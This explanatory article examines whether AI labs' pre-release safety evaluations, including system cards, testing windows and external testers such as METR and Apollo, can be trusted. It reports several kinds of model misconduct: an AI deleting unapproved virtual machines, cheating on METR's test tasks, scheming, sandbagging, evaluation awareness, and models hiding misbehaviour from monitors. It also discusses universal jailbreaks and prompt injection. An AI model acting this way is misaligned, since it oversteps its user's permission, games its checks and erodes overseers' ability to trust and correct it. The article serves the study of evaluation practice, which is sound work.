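# Can AI labs' safety evaluations of reasoning models be trusted when release follows quickly?

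## What does a published safety evaluation claim?

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish a report on safety testing, called a system card, with each major release. In it, the company describes the dangers its staff tested for, what they found, and the safeguards it put in place. There is no common standard for what a card must include, and companies sometimes give little detail about how they reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

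Many of these models are now reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text, the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies often show users only a summary of that text. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader rewards the successful attempts, and the model shifts towards the kind of reasoning that earned the rewards. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, because new capabilities need less training than before. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up with the faster releases.

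OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026, is a recent example. It covers three reasoning models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest. Much of the card concerns everyday faults. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy, and it scores the models on invented facts, health advice and social bias. The conclusions that matter most for release are in a chapter on severe harm. OpenAI treats all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and finds that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

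### From a test score to a release decision

"High" is a term from OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy on which safeguards each capability level requires before anyone may use or release a model. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High in a category if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm, and OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

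The procedure starts with automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI picked in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has reached High or Critical, or ask for slower evidence, such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand.

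If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report explaining how the harm could happen, which protections are meant to prevent it and how well they work. The group considers the report, along with the risk that other companies' models already pose, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process.

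The framework leaves the verdict to "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so no score decides it alone. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, that it has treated models as over a threshold even without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule this out.

A low score is also weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different testers or tools. Test results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, agent software or further training. In its framework, OpenAI tells staff to use the strongest settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even then, OpenAI regards the result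 as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

OpenAI has since begun to replace the rules it applied to GPT-5.6. Within a month of the card's publication, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a later model, Astra. Later that month, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage in a model's life, from sandboxed research to use by OpenAI's own employees to public release. Adding earlier reviews is an improvement on a single review before release, but the company still reviews its own work.

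### Who runs the tests

The developer's own teams run most of the tests and write the card, including its summaries of what outsiders found. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI seeks independent evaluations of a model's capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A handful of external evaluators do most of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a software task a model can complete on its own, though it did not consider its figure for Sol robust, because the model cheated so often.
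- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own while it appears to cooperate.
- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests how far models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests for dangerous capabilities, for sabotage and for weak safeguards.
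- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.

None of these evaluations certifies a model as safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's February 2025 name change, says the science is too young for that. In September 2026, Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. He also called their results some of the best evidence the industry has.

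### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures whether a model can do harm if someone directs it to. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network and had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on it. According to the card, Sol finished the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it already has a foothold inside. It added that real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation.

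A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. OpenAI ran one by taking records of its employees' coding sessions, cutting them off partway, and having Sol and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the continuations from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the same trend when it monitored real use internally. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them under those names, so it deleted three others without asking, and work may have been lost. OpenAI reports that such behaviour remains rare in absolute terms and that it has seen no case of level 4, an action that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

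An obvious weak point of the replay method is that a replayed session may not resemble a real one. OpenAI checked this by having a model pick the real session from pairs containing one of each. The model picked the replay 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart, so the replays were decent but slightly imperfect imitations.

A safeguard test measures whether someone can get past the protections around a model. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many different requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the protections on, the best one succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks. After engineers strengthened the protections, its success rate fell to 0%.

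That zero applies to only one attack. UK AISI also tested the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

Which kind of test matters most depends on how capable the model is. If a model is too weak to cause severe harm, capability tests alone can justify releasing it. Once OpenAI treats a model as High capability, the case for release has to rest largely on its safeguards. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both hacking and biology.

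### How OpenAI arrived at "High" in biology

The biology verdict is the easiest to follow. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge of how to rescue an experiment that has gone wrong. It therefore tests the models on troubleshooting.

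| Test | Content | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions from SecureBio on laboratory scenarios | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among 36 virologists | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 PhD scientists | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 84.1% (Terra), counting refusals as correct |
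| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 PhD scientists | 48.0% (Sol) |

Three of the four scores are above the threshold. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score so near the top that the tests hardly distinguish between them. The new models scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on both. OpenAI treats the models as High as a precaution, and adds that wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much better people do lab work with a model's help, could still change the conclusion.

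This reasoning involves a fair amount of guesswork. Answering questions about a failed experiment is very different from guiding a novice through one, and the experts' scores come from small groups. But the guesswork doesn't matter very much for this verdict, because if OpenAI is wrong and the models are not really High, some biologists will run into unnecessary refusals.

The other conclusion, that the models are *not* Critical in biology, is less secure. It rests on three tests of biological design, and no model passed the threshold on any of them. In one, the model predicts which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Sol scored 0.529, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and the threshold is 0.600. OpenAI describes that threshold as preliminary and bases it on advice from experts inside and outside the company. If the threshold were 0.5, both Sol and GPT-5.5,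 which scored 0.528, would have passed. Outsiders can't tell from the card why 0.600 is the right threshold, though nothing suggests that it is wrong.

The link between test results and the threshold is even harder to trace for self-improvement. A model is rated High in this category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Sol did better than earlier models, though OpenAI notes that the models still solve only some of the difficult cases. Converting a share of solved bugs into a number of assistants takes judgment, even though the bugs may well be the most concrete evidence in the set.

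### What it would take to trust the result

Negative findings (not Critical, not High, no sabotage seen) therefore need the most trust. If one is a false negative, meaning the test missed a real danger, nobody builds the protection that the danger calls for. Whether to believe a negative finding depends on four questions.

A short evaluation can miss problems because elicitation is slow, and an evaluator who runs out of time reports only what the model has shown by then. SecureBio disclosed in a statement quoted by NPR that it had four business days with Astra.

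The model that was tested may not be the one that customers get. Testers may have used a checkpoint, a version saved during training, which can differ from the released model. They may also have tested a related model. To rule out Critical cyber capability, for example, OpenAI had Sol try to break into widely used, well-defended software. It then inferred, reasonably but without direct proof, that Terra and Luna also lack this capability, because they are smaller and do worse on easier tests.

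A model that recognises it is being evaluated may not behave as it normally would, and extra testing time does not help if the behaviour being tested for never appears. UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted, but urged caution about this result, partly because Sol sometimes showed awareness that it was being tested.

The safeguards section of OpenAI's card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. That's a sensible reason, but it means outside readers have to take the company's word for what the full report contains. They don't have to do that for METR's work on Sol, because METR published its own report and OpenAI's card links to it.

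## How long do testers get before release?

A testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the deadline for its findings. SecureBio's window for Astra was four business days. Testing windows became a public issue on April 11, 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its new models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. They were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

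The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, went through six months of testing, while o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, got days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* notes that one person told a newspaper the GPT-4 tests had turned up dangerous capabilities two months in. If so, testers with a week would probably have missed them.

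The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most expensive misuse tests only on older, weaker models. In those tests, staff fine-tune a model (train it further) on specialised data, such as biology data, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

OpenAI disputed this account. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster and that the versions it gave testers were nearly identical to the ones it released. It also replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

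Neither account is easy to check, because the critics were anonymous and the reply contained no figures. According to the o3 system card, which OpenAI published later that month, METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini "spanned 15 days". That is far less than six months but longer than the "less than a week" that some testers described, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Both figures could be true, since different testers can get different amounts of time. The card also describes a "helpful-only" version of o3 that OpenAI trained to answer every request, for use in its own tests. That training removes refusals but doesn't teach the model any new biology, so it doesn't really answer the complaint about fine-tuning.

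GPT-4 is also a less certain baseline than it seems. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, but its system card doesn't state how long any of them had access, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, outside testers had access to various versions for about two and a half months before launch. The final check may still have been very short, since Windows Central recalls a 2024 report that OpenAI rushed the launch and sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

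### The windows on record

The figures below for o3 and GPT-4.5 come from OpenAI's system cards. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) writes that METR had access for seven days. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, come from a dated log METR published of its work, and those for Astra come from SecureBio's statement to NPR. The other figures come from passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. They are somewhat less reliable because miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, only spot-checked it, and advises readers to check the original documents for anything they need verified.

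| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks", depending on the account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
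| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to preliminary report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; access began 12 days before release |
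| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These figures are probably not representative. Many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, as miclchen warns, and the list's only entry for Google DeepMind is "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Disclosure also hasn't steadily improved. In November 2025, METR published an almost day-by-day account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven months later, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no dates.

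The number of days testers have access also doesn't show how much work they can do. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, from April 2 to April 9, but only six were weekdays. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release, but its findings had to reach Anthropic in time for the system card. Stein and colleagues, as quoted by miclchen, put the window for both UK AISI and Apollo at less than a week, and Anthropic called the arrangement "fairly short notice". The amount of work also depends on how many people are testing. Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5 and spent several weeks on it, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and hardly an outsider.

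With those caveats, the record only partly fits the Financial Times story. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven months before the story appeared, so very short windows were not new in the spring of 2025. METR's windows then grew, reaching three weeks for GPT-5. Some more recent figures are more worrying, because two evaluators got less time with newer and more capable models. UK AISI went from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6, less than three months later. SecureBio went from eight days with GPT-5.5 to four business days with Astra. CAISI's window, however, stayed at a week for both Claude models.

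The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, describes at least 20 business days for testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as quoted by miclchen. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators from the same year, gives the same number, but only for "substantially novel systems" and with the softer phrase "often necessary".

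No window in the table clearly reaches the recommended 20 business days (four weeks). GPT-5 comes closest, with exactly 20 weekdays from METR's first access on July 10, 2025 through the day before release. But METR did its work in three weeks and delivered preliminary results on August 1, after 17 weekdays. SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time with Astra, and UK AISI had less than that with Opus 4.6. The windows for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 predate the Code, so it would be unfair to judge them by it.

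### What takes the time

METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the best view of how testers spend the days of an evaluation. METR's main test is a suite of 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR uses the results to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR got a first checkpoint on November 4, 2025. The next day it got a version with a visible chain of thought and sent OpenAI questions about the model's training. It received a new checkpoint on November 7 and answers to the most important questions on November 10. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was the final one, then on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

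Apart from passages that clearly concern the early checkpoint, the published report contains only results from after METR was told about the bug. So METR had about two days to redo its measurements before the preliminary report, which it managed because the tests were ready and mostly automatic. A one-week window would have closed on November 11, a day before METR learned of the bug, and the report would have been based on results that OpenAI itself no longer trusted.

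The measurements also needed a lot of correction. METR's headline estimate was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. When staff read through failed runs, they found that some tasks were broken, for instance because they relied on tools the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, would have inflated the estimate. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them decided that 14 were real. Counting those 14 as successes would have given an estimate of about 3 hours 48 minutes.

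None of this changed METR's conclusion, because METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. But the two corrections move the score in opposite directions, so an evaluator without time to read the runs can't know whether the raw score is too high or too low. If a model is close to a threshold, correcting the score could change the conclusion.

Elicitation is also easy to cut short. METR compared its own agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, with OpenAI's Codex software. With Codex, the model's estimated time horizon was below an hour. The comparison is imperfect because METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks, but the gap is large, and an evaluator who had tried only Codex would have seriously underrated the model. In a seven-day window, METR ran "quick experiments" (the phrase used in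 OpenAI's card) on GPT-4.5, using agent software it had tuned for a different model, o1. The results matched the scores OpenAI had shared with METR, which is somewhat reassuring.

Testers also need time to read the model's reasoning. METR used a monitor and human readers to check 81 transcripts with a visible chain of thought for signs that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was underperforming on purpose. The monitor flagged seven runs, and the readers found that all were false alarms. METR described the sample as very limited, drew no confident conclusions from it, and hoped to cover the transcripts of all its main tests in future.

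Short testing periods also limit repeat runs. The model attempted each of two projects five times and failed every time. Each project would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and three of the five attempts at each used the early checkpoint. Staff have to score these projects by hand, so more attempts would have taken more days. A model with a success rate of well over a third could still fail all five attempts.

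Designing new tests takes longest. METR wrote in the same report that it had very few tasks longer than 20 hours and was working on more. An evaluator can't build such tasks in the week before a launch, so if the existing tests turn out to be too easy for a new model, or the wrong kind, it can't replace them in time.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second one on January 26. It released the model on February 5, twelve days after Apollo first got access. The system card doesn't state how long Apollo could use the model, but Apollo has indicated that it was less than twelve days, according to miclchen.

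Apollo concluded that judging Opus 4.6 properly would need experiments it had yet to develop. It expected developing them to take significant time, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment" of the model "at this stage", according to the card as quoted by miclchen. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's formal assessment.

Declining to give an assessment was the honest choice. Apollo could have run its usual scenarios and reported that it saw no scheming, but readers might have given that result too much weight. Still, readers of the card had no verdict from Apollo on scheming, its specialty, on launch day. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the model, but three working days and one week are not much time to develop new experiments either.

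Apollo had tests and chose not to rely on them, which also complicates the usual complaint that evaluators with short windows run the same tests with less care. Twelve more days might not have been enough, depending on how long the new experiments would have taken. Apollo probably needed access to earlier versions of the model months before, to find out sooner that its tests no longer fitted.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

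Some of the cost of a short window can be put into numbers. Suppose that a model does something dangerous, such as deleting files that nobody told it to touch, in 1 run out of every 1,000. The chance that any one run is clean is 0.999. If the runs are independent, the chance that 500 in a row are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 61%. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is what remains:

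1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who does 500 runs is more likely than not to miss it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs 0.999^*n* to be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 runs.

Now suppose that each run takes eight hours, because the tasks are long, and that the evaluator can do 100 runs at the same time, day and night. Three thousand runs then take ten days. With the same set-up, other windows work out like this:

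| Window (calendar days) | Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 900 | 59% | 9% |
| 7 | 2,100 | 88% | 19% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 28 (20 business days) | 8,400 | over 99.9% | 57% |

How much a rate of 1 in 1,000 matters depends on how many people use the model. If customers start a million such tasks a day, the model does the dangerous thing about a thousand times a day.

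By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who sees no incidents in *n* runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 3/*n*. Five hundred runs without an incident rule out only rates above about 1 in 167. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran ten trials on each of three fictional scenarios in which a model can turn to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. The model never took the harmful action, but the 30 runs pooled are still compatible with it doing so at a rate of nearly 1 in 10.

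The calculation makes the evaluator's job look easier than it is. Running one scenario 3,000 times still tests only one situation, and a behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test won't appear in any number of runs. The model may also recognise the scenario as a test. Even when the behaviour does appear, a person or monitor has to notice it. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of models reasoning about deliberate underperformance. At that detection rate, a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 behaviour takes about 3,800 runs, or nearly 13 days.

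More computing power, however, can shorten testing. With 1,000 runs in parallel instead of 100, the ten days shrink to one, so a developer who can't delay a launch could at least give evaluators more capacity. Staff review time would then become the constraint. METR's cheating monitor flagged 7% of runs, about half of them wrongly. At that rate, 3,000 runs would give staff about 210 transcripts to read, each covering eight hours of work.

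### Do the short windows matter that much?

Developers can reasonably say that the time external testers get understates how much testing a model receives, because their own staff start much earlier. OpenAI writes in its system card for o3 that it ran automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions, then a final automated round on the versions it was about to launch. It did the same for GPT-4.5. A week of testing by METR is in addition to the months in which OpenAI watched the same kinds of scores rise. If a model had suddenly become far more capable, OpenAI would very likely have noticed before any outsider had access.

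This is a strong answer to the fear that a capable model could be released with hardly any testing, but a weaker reason to believe the company, because the company itself does the testing throughout training. Testing during training also supports giving outsiders access earlier. The system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both include the warning that tests on a fully trained model allow third parties to give only "limited safety assurances", and both mention testing during development as one remedy. If staff can test intermediate versions for months, the company could also share some of those versions with outside evaluators, and an evaluator in Apollo's position would discover the need for new experiments in time to run them.

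OpenAI's other argument was that automation speeds up testing. METR's two-day repeat of its tests in November 2025 is good evidence for this, since nobody could have redone the work by hand in that time. Automation helps most when a test already exists and still gives useful scores, and much less once models have become too capable for the test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the model did so well on so many of Anthropic's tests that the company was going ahead largely on impressions. He also objects that Claude did most of the evaluation reported in the system card. His tone is polemical, but the objection is fair, because a model that grades another version of itself could share its blind spots. People can check a sample of its grades, but that takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

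The argument that small updates need less testing has the most detailed support. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, whose time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so it could build on its three weeks of work on the earlier model. To cover future models too, METR resampled its past measurements many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections, a near-worst case, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR settled on 20 hours as a conservative ceiling and judged that a model at that level would still be very unlikely to cause the catastrophes it was assessing.

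This seems like a sensible way to handle frequent releases. One careful evaluation gives a margin of several months, and for each update in that period the evaluator mainly needs to check that the model still follows the trend. The 20 business days in AEF-1 are meant for substantially novel systems, which is consistent with this approach.

But someone has to establish that an update is small. METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements, for example that the model's capabilities were in line with the computing power behind it, and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. It also couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

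The margin can also disappear. When METR tested Sol in June 2026, on a newer version of its task suite, its standard method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The central estimate is below the old ceiling, but the upper end of the interval is twice that ceiling, and METR didn't consider the number robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's scores for other benchmarks. The inference is reasonable and may well be correct, but it makes the outside evaluation depend heavily on the company's own information.

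An extra month of querying a model from outside would do little to address one concern METR raised in Sol's case. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed incidents of open misbehaviour, but it was more worried about a future model that shows none because it has learned to hide its misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers that "impossible to validate" with traditional tests before release, since evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

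### Reports that came after the launch

The launch date sets evaluators' deadlines, because the developer wants their findings in the system card. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a dated index, lists the reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 under the dates OpenAI released those models. Nobody outside METR and OpenAI therefore had a chance to question the evidence before customers got the models.

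Other reports came out well after the launch. METR published its work on GPT-4o on August 7, 2024, twelve weeks after the release. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is dated April 4, at least five weeks later. In the passage miclchen quotes from the Claude 3.7 report, METR says it did most of the work in one week, so the extra weeks didn't necessarily go into testing.

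A report published after release can still be useful, since the company can add safeguards or restrict access once the model is on sale. An evaluator may also prefer to publish a careful report in April rather than a hasty one in February. But the findings can't have influenced the decision to release unless the company saw them privately beforehand.

Developers have also published some of their own safety documents late. According to the list of changes in the Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report for the model on February 10, five days after the model went on sale, and then added links to it in the card. The delay was short, and the card already included a long assessment of the model. But anyone looking on launch day for outside or in-depth evidence on whether Opus 4.6 might work against its developer would have found neither Apollo's assessment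 nor Anthropic's own report.

METR's report on Sol came out in better order. It is dated June 26, 2026, about two weeks before the GPT-5.6 system card.

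## Do the tests cover what is released?

An evaluator who finishes two weeks before a launch, as METR did with Sol, has tested the model as it stood then. The developer can keep training the model and changing the instructions, tools and filters around it until launch and afterwards.

### Early and final versions

Claude Opus 4 shows that the released version of a model can behave differently from the one tested. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and recommended that Anthropic not release the model. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo later compared that checkpoint with the released version. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released version schemed half as often as the early one when the prompt gave it no goal and no push to pursue one. That rate was still higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the prompt pushed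 hard towards a goal, the two versions did not differ significantly.

Anyone who judged the released model by the early result would therefore have thought it worse than it was, at least in the first setting. Overestimating the risk is the safer mistake, but late training can also make a model more capable or more inclined to break rules. A clean result on the early version would then make the released model seem safer than it is. Apollo is still unsure whether its advice against release was right or too cautious.

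Models also change after launch, so the name on a system card can cover several slightly different models over a year. UK AISI lists changes that it thinks may call for retesting, such as access to web search or other software, training for a specific field, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also lists third-party advances that let users get more out of the same model. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

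OpenAI has mostly asked outsiders to trust that tested and released versions match. In 2025 it called them nearly identical, and it simply told METR which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. Running the same tests on both versions and publishing both sets of scores would be better evidence. Apollo Research came close to this with Sol. According to its web page *Scheming research*, which includes summaries of its work for system cards, it compared Sol with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models and found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. Comparing scores would reveal a change as large as the one in Opus 4, though matching scores wouldn't prove that two versions are the same, since they could differ on something nobody tested. When the tests are automatic, running them on both versions would probably take only an extra day or two.

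### Which risks the cards cover

The company also chooses which risks to test. Besides the three severe-harm categories, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes tests of harmful content, accidental deletion of data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers many of the same risks. It also includes separate evaluations of user wellbeing, honesty and the safety of agents, and a long assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic has also published separate results on eating disorders, political even-handedness and questions with false premises.

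Both companies test a great deal, and the larger gaps are in what each test covers. OpenAI uses prompts that earlier models handled badly for its harmful-content tests, and it runs them on the model without the product's filters. A bad score doesn't measure how often customers will get harmful content from the product, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way.

OpenAI also published a forecast of everyday behaviour, but it covers only Sol, not Terra or Luna, and excludes conversations with images or other media. OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in sexual content that breaks its rules, from 0.05% to 0.07% of conversation turns, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad mental-health responses. It judged that Sol still met its "safety bar" for sexual content but gave no figure for the bar next to the result.

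External testing doesn't even out these differences. Apollo's summary of its tests on Meta's Muse Spark includes sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) and evaluation awareness. Its summary for Sol lists strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage. Some of the difference may be in the labels, because sandbagging can count as a kind of scheming. But readers can't tell from the two summaries whether Sol or Muse Spark is more likely to copy itself elsewhere, even though Apollo tested both.

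### One prompt or a whole conversation

A benchmark often grades one answer to one prompt, while customers hold long conversations with a model, connect it to their files and let it run for hours. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a company adds its own data, guardrails and multi-step workflows. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result.

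In a November 13, 2026 paper, Anthropic argued against single-prompt tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that he is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

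Anthropic also objects to measuring safety by refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but a suicidal person may need a kind answer and a referral to human help. The company therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that ran over several turns. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%, according to CFO Dive. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* adds that the gap is wide enough for single-prompt scores to rank leading models in the wrong order. A company that picks the model with the best single-prompt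 score could end up with one of the weaker ones.

Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of bad requests, and a user makes ten such requests in one conversation. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Under Anthropic's grading rule, the same model would fail 5% of single-prompt tests and 40% of ten-turn tests. Real attackers succeed more often, because they learn from each refusal what to change in the next attempt. Multi-turn tests are useful mainly for measuring that extra advantage, and they have to account for the number of attempts to isolate it.

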